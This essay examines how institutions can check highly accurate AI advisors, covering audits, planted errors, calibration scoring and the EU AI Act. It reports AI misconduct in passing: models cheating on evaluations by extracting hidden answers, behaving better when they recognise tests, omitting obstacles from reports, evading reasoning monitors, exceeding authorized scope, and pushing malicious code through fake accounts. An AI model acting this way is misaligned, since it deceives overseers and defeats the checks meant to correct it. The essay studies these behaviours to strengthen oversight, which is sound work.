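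By late 2026 the best of these systems could do some kinds of expert work better than almost anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By then the model had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI tells customers they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

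Agents have spread fastest in programming, as the title of The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* suggests. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Adobe uses the agent to build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and Garner Health has set it up for all 550 of its employees.

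### What a record on one task says about another

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the mathematics problems but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks done on an ordinary computer. People who can solve research problems in mathematics can usually fill in a form, so a manager who judged the model as she would judge a person might expect too much of it on computer tasks.

Even on a single test, a model's score can depend on its harness, the software that passes the model its tasks and stores its earlier work. The software developer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a harness that OpenAI had built, but 62.7% with the test's default harness. An institution that connects the model to its own software can't assume that the model will match the higher score.

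METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its final score depended heavily on which cheating attempts METR detected and how METR counted them.

Models change too quickly for an institution to build an adequate record of its own. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the report on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. An office that checked ten answers against the truth every working day would have checked about 530 between those dates. If it found no errors, the 3/n rule would put an upper bound of just under 0.6% on the error rate. If the answers were spread evenly over ten unrelated fields, the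 bound in each field would be nearly 6%. The office would then have to start again with the new model.

A model can also change without getting a new name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes an October update to two models that kept their names. Investors had a similar problem with AAA ratings because the label stayed the same while the securities behind it changed.

The record of older models is still some evidence about newer ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier Claude models as one argument that the latest are unlikely to be severely misaligned, that is, to pursue aims their developers did not intend. But it lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A new version can also get worse in one respect while improving in others. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026, quoted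 in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An institution that trusted the older model's reports would have reason to read the new one's more carefully.

### When institutions share a model

Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all five will reject only about one good applicant in 100,000. If they all give the same information to the same AI model, they will all reject the same one in ten, and applying elsewhere won't help. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that later research extended the concern to different products that are built on the same model and can inherit the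 same biases.

Asking a model the same question several times is also a poor substitute for asking several advisors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had copies of one model forecast the answers to 50 questions and measured how closely their errors matched. The correlation was about 0.68, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean identical ones. If n forecasters' errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasters:

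n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the formula's value can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5. In the experiment, a market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that models can seem to agree too much simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 95% of easy questions right and 45% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each is right 70% of the time overall, so if their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 9% of them. Yet even if their errors are independent among the easy questions and among the hard ones, both will be wrong on about 15% of all questions.

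That is a good reason not to blame every shared error on shared training. But whatever the cause, an institution that asks a second model for a second opinion is most likely to get a wrong answer on the questions the first model also gets wrong.

### How readily people accept the answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages automation bias. Most experiments on that bias measure whether people give a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) instead measures whether people would decline to answer.

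In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. Some could consult an AI model, and the researchers had chosen questions that it nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, half the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer.

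| Experiment | No money at stake, without AI | No money at stake, with AI | Money at stake, without AI | Money at stake, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (AI answer appeared automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI were right about 9% of the time and people without it about 28%. Some participants must therefore have dropped answers they would have got right without AI. Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 without money at stake, and from 38 to 74 with money at stake.

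Payment helped only partly. In experiment 3, it reduced people's average use of the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six and raised their share of right answers from 11% to 16%. But they still got about 76% of the questions wrong, which works out to an average loss of 36 cents. People without AI lost about three cents, and anyone who left every question blank would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI. Many had probably used chatbots successfully on other subjects, and some newer models often got most of the questions right when the researchers tried them. Taking the advice was therefore less foolish than the results suggest. Confidence of about 75 is harder to defend, since the participants had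 seen no evidence that this AI was accurate.

Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, most of the extra answers will be correct, but institutions could still lose a useful signal. A clerk who admits she doesn't know may refer the case to a specialist, whereas a clerk with a confident answer from a chatbot has no reason to.

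People who supervise AI agents also approve most of what they see. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command. The Decoder reports that as users gain experience, they let the agent work without asking in more of their sessions. New users do this in about 20% of sessions.

Most commands are harmless, so high approval rates don't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 requests, so the testers' vigilance seems to have worn off within hours. The project was set up for the study and the testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they might have taken more care at work. Users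 do examine some requests more closely, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

### Experts who used AI too little

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found that skilled people can lose more by ignoring AI than by believing it. In a trivia tournament, 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI systems, then gave a final answer. They failed to use correct suggestions in 3.9% of their opportunities and were misled by wrong ones in 1.7%.

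The AI advice did the most harm when one system repeated the players' wrong answer, in which case the players rejected the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. The systems' displayed confidence figures helped little, because relying on them when players and AI disagreed was about as good as guessing.

On other questions, the AI systems could answer on their own, and the team lost points if the answer was wrong. Players could mute a system to stop it from answering. Muting gained points for eight of the nine teams, but 73% of the mutings came later than was best. Players therefore often trusted the systems to act alone for too long, even though they trusted them too little when judging a particular answer.

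Several differences from the film experiments probably made over-reliance less common in the tournament. The players were experts, they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and they learned about the systems' mistakes as they played. When one system answered "Willy Wonka" and the right answer was Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it. The systems also used older models such as GPT-4.1 and answered only 30–80% of the questions correctly. Players might be much less sceptical of a model that errs once in a hundred questions.

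### Records earned under test

Unlike a credit score, which is the same whether a lender or a researcher requests it, a recent AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, in which case its test results don't reflect how it behaves in ordinary use. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized safety tests and told the researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

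According to OpenAI's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Researchers look for such signs in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read this reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognized tests without mentioning it. If so, counting how often a model mentions a test will underestimate how often it recognizes one.

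peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect on behaviour. The post, on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line may have worked partly as a warning. But anyone who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the line would have put its cheating rate at about a fifth of what it was without it.

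Improvements in test results can be hard to interpret. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better in the institute's tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If the models behaved better because they knew they were being tested, they could be no safer in ordinary use.

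A perfect test result has the same weakness. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized scope in a new test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, had done so 48% of the time. Within a week of publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Even a thousand clean results would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate only for situations that the model treats like the test.

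Anthropic accepts in its risk report that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Three METR staff members, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the report could confidently rule out misalignment. This reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, even if every past model has behaved well.

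The outside evaluators also depended on the companies they evaluated. Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review, although METR says nothing was redacted and the reviewers' conclusions didn't change. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest because they depended on the banks whose securities they rated, though METR at least disclosed its terms.

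### AI systems that check other AI systems

Since people approve so much without looking, an institution might use a second AI system to check the first. If the checker is a copy of the same model and answers the question again, it will repeat many of the first one's errors. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time and two copies' errors have the correlation of 0.68 found in the forecasting experiment. Both copies will be wrong on about 7% of the questions (0.1² + 0.68 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the second will miss about 71% of the first one's errors. An equally accurate checker with independent errors would miss only 10%.

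AI checkers can also trust other software too much. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models pieces of code and asked whether each contained a security flaw. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing one was missing (a false alarm). The models could test either claim by reading the code.

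False assurances lowered the detection rate for real flaws by 11 percentage points in one model and by 13 to 19 points in four of seven others. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. Similarly, the students in the simulated cockpit missed events that their computer aid failed to announce, and experienced radiologists resisted false alarms about aneurysms.

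Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The most successful instruction in the first round of tests was to treat assurances as claims to verify, but it failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. They got better results by having the model check each note against the code in a separate step and then showing it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. The study covered only short pieces of C and C++ code, but it suggests that an AI checker needs to examine the evidence itself before it relies on another tool's all-clear.

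### When human overrides make results worse

Some AI checkers are already much better than the people they replace. Anthropic tested one called auto mode, which reviews Claude Code's actions and blocks risky ones, on the same dangerous commands it had shown to 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%), and the testers blocked 143 (13.6%). On this evidence, requiring a person to approve every command is less safe than letting auto mode do it.

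Adding human review to auto mode would achieve little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. If a command needed approval from both auto mode and a person, together they would have stopped 943. If the person could overrule auto mode's blocks, and decided as the testers did, they would have stopped only 137. Users might look harder at a command that auto mode had already blocked, but the result still depends heavily on whether they can remove its blocks or only add their own.

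Anthropic sells Claude Code and wants it to work for longer without interruption, so it has an interest in these results. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands and leaves out the drawbacks of blocking harmless ones. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

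The argument for fewer overrides also applies outside programming. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that people and AI working together often do no better than whichever of them is better alone. Most bail judges who overrode an algorithm also did worse than the algorithm.

Overrides become harder to justify as the AI improves. Suppose an AI advisor answers 1,000 questions and an overseer corrects half of its errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she corrects 25 answers, and she helps overall only if she wrongly changes fewer than 25 of the 950 right ones, or about 2.6%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she corrects five answers and must wrongly change fewer than five of the 990 right ones, or about 0.5%. Few people are that accurate on difficult questions. Her overrides may still be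 worthwhile if the errors she corrects are far more harmful than the ones she introduces, but someone has to show that they are.

This argument also requires knowing that the AI is more accurate than its overseers on the questions at hand. Researchers can check this in an afternoon for dangerous commands, because they know which commands are dangerous. With advice on a merger or a prison policy, it may take years to learn whether the advice was right, and by then the institution will be using a different model. Even Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions before high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. People may review these actions better than the testers did if they have only a few such decisions to make, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands.

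## Safeguards for overseeing a highly accurate AI advisor

When an AI advisor is right 99% of the time, an official who overrules it will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. People choose their overrides badly even when the AI is less accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice had been right in about two-thirds of those. More detailed displays changed how often people followed the AI, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, in which attempts to improve how people rely on AI helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

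Making reviewers more doubtful is therefore not enough. An institution needs to find out which answers are wrong, or at least how often the AI is wrong. Most safeguards do only one of these well.

### A first opinion before the AI's answer

Officials can record their own answer before they see the AI's. This keeps their judgment independent, as blind verification does at the FBI, and a disagreement with the AI marks a case that deserves a closer look.

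Earlier studies of AI advice had already tried this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people before they can simply accept an answer. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its answer and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. These are the results for choosing the ingredient when the AI was wrong:

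| | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. Across all the questions, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% without them. The designs must therefore have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, although Buçinca and colleagues did not test that difference. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 1% of the time, the forcing designs would cause more errors than they prevented.

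Professionals who answer before seeing an AI's advice also tend to stick to their answers. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's, even after accounting for whether the person or the AI was right.

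Asking doctors for their own opinion before showing them the AI's did not improve diagnoses in a trial with 70 American doctors. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 82% for doctors who answered first and 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors scored 75% without AI. Among doctors who followed the instructions, those who answered first took about a minute and a half longer per case.

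The trial also showed that the AI's independence needs protecting. The researchers told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but doctors had pasted in their answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI hadn't seen the doctor's answer, its list included all three in only 3% of cases. An institution should therefore have the AI and the person each commit to an answer before seeing the other's.

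First opinions seem most useful for choosing which cases to send to a third person, who can examine the evidence afresh. This doesn't catch errors that the official and the AI share. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, an eye-screening study, makes the same point about arbitration, which can correct the AI only when the human readers haven't made the same mistake.

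### Planted errors

Airport security staff may search bags for months without seeing a bomb. Many airports use software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners press a button when they spot the weapon, then learn that it was a test. This lets the airport measure each screener's detection rate and gives screeners regular practice at finding something.

Planting errors in the AI's answers matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, volunteers searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. However, people raise more false alarms when they expect more targets,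 so planted errors can lead reviewers to reject more of an accurate AI's correct answers.

Staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center prepare whole cases with known answers and submit them as if they came from the police. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed about 900 of these blind tests and recognized only 51 as tests. In a later study of 144 blind fingerprint cases, examiners made no false matches, but they did make other kinds of error. These results are better evidence of examiners' accuracy than the FBI's proficiency tests, which were easy and which examiners knew they were taking. But realistic cases take time to make, and the laboratory needs staff who can submit them without the analysts finding out.

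A reviewer can do well on planted errors and still miss real ones. In 2015, American news outlets reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One investigator had a fake bomb taped to his back. A test that adds pictures of threats to bag X-rays could not have revealed that weakness, because the bomb was not in a bag. Similarly, an AI's mistakes may be more plausible than any an institution thinks to plant.

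Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this problem when AI systems write and check software. It divides the share of the writer's own errors that the checker misses by the share of independently planted errors that it misses:

ρ = (miss rate on the writer's errors) / (miss rate on planted errors)

If a checker misses 60% of the writer's errors but only 20% of the planted ones, ρ, the ratio of the two miss rates, is 3. A value of 1 would mean the writer and checker fail independently. The same calculation would work for a human reviewer, but the institution first needs to know about some of the AI's real errors, including ones the reviewer missed.

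### Random audits against the truth

An audit can find those real errors. The auditor picks answers at random and works out the correct ones from the original evidence, preferably without seeing what the AI said. Because the auditor chooses cases after the AI has answered them, there is less risk than in a laboratory evaluation that the AI will recognize a test and answer differently.

If the AI's error rate is e and the auditor checks m cases, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^m. Setting this equal to 95% and solving for m gives:

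| Error rate | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a predictor starts making a tenth as many errors, auditors need about ten times as many checks to confirm that its error rate is that low, by the 3/n rule. Estimating the rate precisely takes even more. An auditor who finds five errors in 500 cases can conclude only that the rate is probably between about 0.3% and 2.3%, so she would struggle to notice if it doubled the following year.

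An overseer can find more errors with the same number of checks by concentrating on unfamiliar cases. Suppose that 9,000 of an AI's 10,000 recommendations are routine and 0.5% of them are wrong, while the other 1,000 are unlike anything in its record and 5.5% of them are wrong. The overall error rate is 1%, so a simple random sample of 500 will contain about five errors. If the overseer checks 300 unfamiliar cases and 200 routine ones, she will find about 17. She then has to weight the two groups by their real sizes, or she will estimate the overall error rate at 3.5%.

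High-stakes cases justify extra checks. If errors are equally likely, checking one case where a mistake would cost $100,000 prevents as much expected loss as checking a hundred where it would cost $1,000. An auditor should still sample some of every group of cases, because her guess about where the AI is weak may be wrong.

### Probabilities that people can see and score

Weather forecasting shows that people can rely on a predictor every day without treating its answers as certain. The US National Weather Service has given the public probabilities of rain since the 1960s. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that its forecasters were well calibrated. A farmer who trusts a forecast of a 70% chance of rain still allows for a dry day. Forecasters learn within a day or so whether it rained, so their employers can score them.

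A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. But the Brier score adds only a small penalty for rounding up to near certainty. An AI that is right 95% of the time and says so averages 0.0475. If it always claims to be 99.9% sure, it averages 0.0499, only 5% worse. Under the logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened, the same exaggeration raises the average from 0.20 to 0.35. An institution worried about false certainty should therefore prefer the logarithmic score.

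Forecasters also need a reason to put accuracy ahead of avoiding complaints. The forecaster Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, predicted a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 5% of the time. Viewers resent unexpected rain much more than an unexpectedly dry day.

Evidence is mixed on how much seeing a probability helps the person making the decision. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence made people rely on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who were also shown the AI's confidence when it was unsure did no better than those who saw only an explanation. Mock jurors, however, took a radiologist's AI less literally once they knew its error rate. Even if reviewers ignore the AI's stated probability, recording it lets the institution check calibration later.

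An institution can score advice only if the advice includes a prediction that can be checked later. Advice to reorganize a department, for example, can be scored if it comes with a forecast such as "there is an 80% chance that waiting times will fall by March."

### Decisions kept free of the prediction

An institution that always acts on a predictor's answers cannot use outcomes to find its errors. It can avoid this by randomly choosing a small share of decisions in which officials either do not see the prediction or do not follow it. In the trials of bail scores, for example, judges saw the score in only half of the cases. Hiding a prediction shows how much it improves officials' decisions, but they may still make the same decision without it. A lender therefore has to accept some of the applicants an AI rejects to learn whether they would repay.

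Suppose an AI rejects 2,000 loan applicants because it gives each a 30% chance of default. The lender picks 100 of them at random and lends to them anyway, and 12 default. The true default rate for the whole group is then probably between 6% and 20%, so these applicants are much safer on average than the AI estimated. The test costs the lender its losses on the 12 bad loans, less the interest on the other 88.

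A medical school once tested its own rejections by accident. In the late 1970s, after the University of Texas Medical School at Houston had chosen its entering class, Texas legislators told it to enlarge the class. The school admitted 50 applicants it had already rejected. Richard DeVaul and colleagues reported in 1987 that these students did about as well as the others, which suggests that the school's interviews were poor predictors.

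Such an experiment would often be unethical. A court can't release people it believes to be dangerous to test a score, and a hospital can't choose at random whose life support to withdraw. Institutions can limit the harm by experimenting only near the cutoff, where the two decisions are almost equally good, but they will then learn little about the cases in which the AI is most confident. Sometimes other institutions can provide the evidence. For example, Korean and Italian hospitals that rarely withdraw life support have provided evidence about predictions made after cardiac arrest.

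### Answers that anyone can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are correct by multiplying them. This check works equally well whether the factors came from a mathematician, an AI or a guess.

Machine-checked proofs extend this to advanced mathematics. The author, who may be an AI, writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Readers need to trust the kernel but not the author. They also have to read the theorem, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Ghanem describes the same limit in software, where formal verification can catch the kinds of fault it covers without relying on the AI that wrote the code, but can't catch a mistake in the specification. For example,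 a benefits program that provably follows its payment table will still underpay people if the amounts in the table are too low.

Most professional advice has no equivalent of the kernel. Whether a company should buy a rival depends on facts nobody has yet, how people will react and what the owners want, so agreed rules can't settle the question. Officials can check a report's quotations, sums and legal citations, but a report with accurate citations can still omit the most important case.

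An AI's explanation does not prove that its answer is correct. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Before paying for an explanation feature, an institution could time its staff checking the AI's answers and solving the same problems themselves.

### How to spend 500 checks on 10,000 recommendations

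The AI above makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and 100 of them are wrong. Officials glance at every recommendation before approving it, and the institution can also check 500 of them fully, which always shows whether they are right. If it chooses those 500 by simple random sampling, it will find about five of the 100 errors. It will have a rough estimate of the error rate, but about 95 errors will remain.

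A quick first opinion might cost a fifth as much as a full check. Suppose reviewers who are right 80% of the time give one on the 500 unfamiliar cases with the highest stakes, all of them yes-or-no questions, and that their errors are independent of the AI's. They will disagree with the AI in about 117 cases, and the AI will be wrong in 22 of those. The institution could then divide its budget like this:

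| Use of the budget | Cost in full checks | AI errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 500 quick first opinions | 100 | – |
| Full checks of the 117 disagreements | 117 | 22 |
| Random checks of the other 500 unfamiliar cases | 100 | 5 or 6 |
| Random checks of routine cases | 133 | about 1 |
| 50 planted errors | 50 | – |

This finds about 28 errors instead of five. The institution should not let the first reviewers settle the disagreements themselves, because they would be wrong in 95 of the 117.

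The 50 planted errors go to the officials who approve recommendations. If the officials catch 30, they probably catch between 45% and 74% of errors of that kind. If they catch only five, their approval adds very little, and the institution could stop requiring it for routine cases and spend the time on more first opinions.

The checks are weakest on routine work. The 133 random checks there have an even chance of finding no errors, and a clean result would be consistent with an error rate as high as 2.3%, more than four times the true rate. A 95% chance of finding at least one routine error would require 598 checks, more than the whole budget. The institution could pool its results over several years, or with other institutions that use the same AI, but only while the model and the mix of cases stay the same. Some of the random checks should also go to cases where the reviewer agreed with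 the AI, because five or six of those answers are wrong.

All these figures are invented. If the reviewers made the same mistakes as the AI, the disagreements would contain far fewer than 22 errors.

### When the overseer cannot judge the answer

The plan depends on people being able to establish the truth, which may be impossible if the AI knows far more than they do. A reviewer who can only guess will disagree with about half of the AI's yes-or-no answers, whether they are right or wrong, so her first opinion is useless for choosing which cases to check. An auditor has nothing to compare the answers with. Nobody in the office can plant a subtle error, and if an outside expert did, the test would only confirm that the reviewer can't spot it. Her power to overrule the AI doesn't help either, because she doesn't know when to use it.

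The safeguards that still work do not require anyone to understand the AI's reasoning. A clerk who knows nothing about credit risk can count how many borrowers defaulted and use the results to score the AI's probabilities. The institution can also choose cases at random in which not to follow the AI's advice, and see what happens. A proof checker can still verify the AI's proofs, provided that someone understands the statement being proved.

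None of these helps much with advice on something like a thirty-year energy policy, because the outcome will come too late to check the advice and no proof is possible. The institution could ask the AI to predict what should happen in the first six months, introduce the policy in stages, and stop if the predictions fail. That would catch some bad advice, but an AI that forecasts six months well may still be wrong about thirty years. A second AI could review the plan, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, and no one can measure how many they share without a set of known errors.

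### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Under Article 14 of the Act, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) suggests that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

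These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late, and lawmakers adopted it in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

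Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since explaining the bias to people in the cockpit experiments prevented only some of their errors. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty to enable awareness falls on providers, even though workload and other conditions at the institution using the system help cause the bias. That institution must appoint competent overseers, but the article doesn't make it responsible for their awareness. Enforcement will be difficult, since proving that an overseer relied too much on the AI often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

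Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer, and in the Mayfield case the FBI's verifiers knew the first examiner's answer. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police and border authorities on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

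A more basic criticism is that human oversight may exist in policy but not in practice. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that most evidence shows people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Requiring a human reviewer therefore makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt and shifts the blame for errors from the agency's leaders to junior staff. The paper predates the AI Act and relied largely on studies of older algorithms, but later experiments with more capable AI have mostly supported its conclusion.

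Green also criticizes official guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping. This guidance would work especially badly with a very accurate advisor. If an AI is right 99% of the time and a reviewer overrules it in 5% of cases to prove she is paying attention, at least four-fifths of her overrides will be mistakes.

Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, include evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification for public approval. Planted errors and audits could supply that evidence, though an agency would have to collect it again whenever the model changed. Regulators enforcing Article 14 must also choose how to test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive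 trials of whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has been trained and has a stop button, but only a trial can test whether she would notice a reason to use it.
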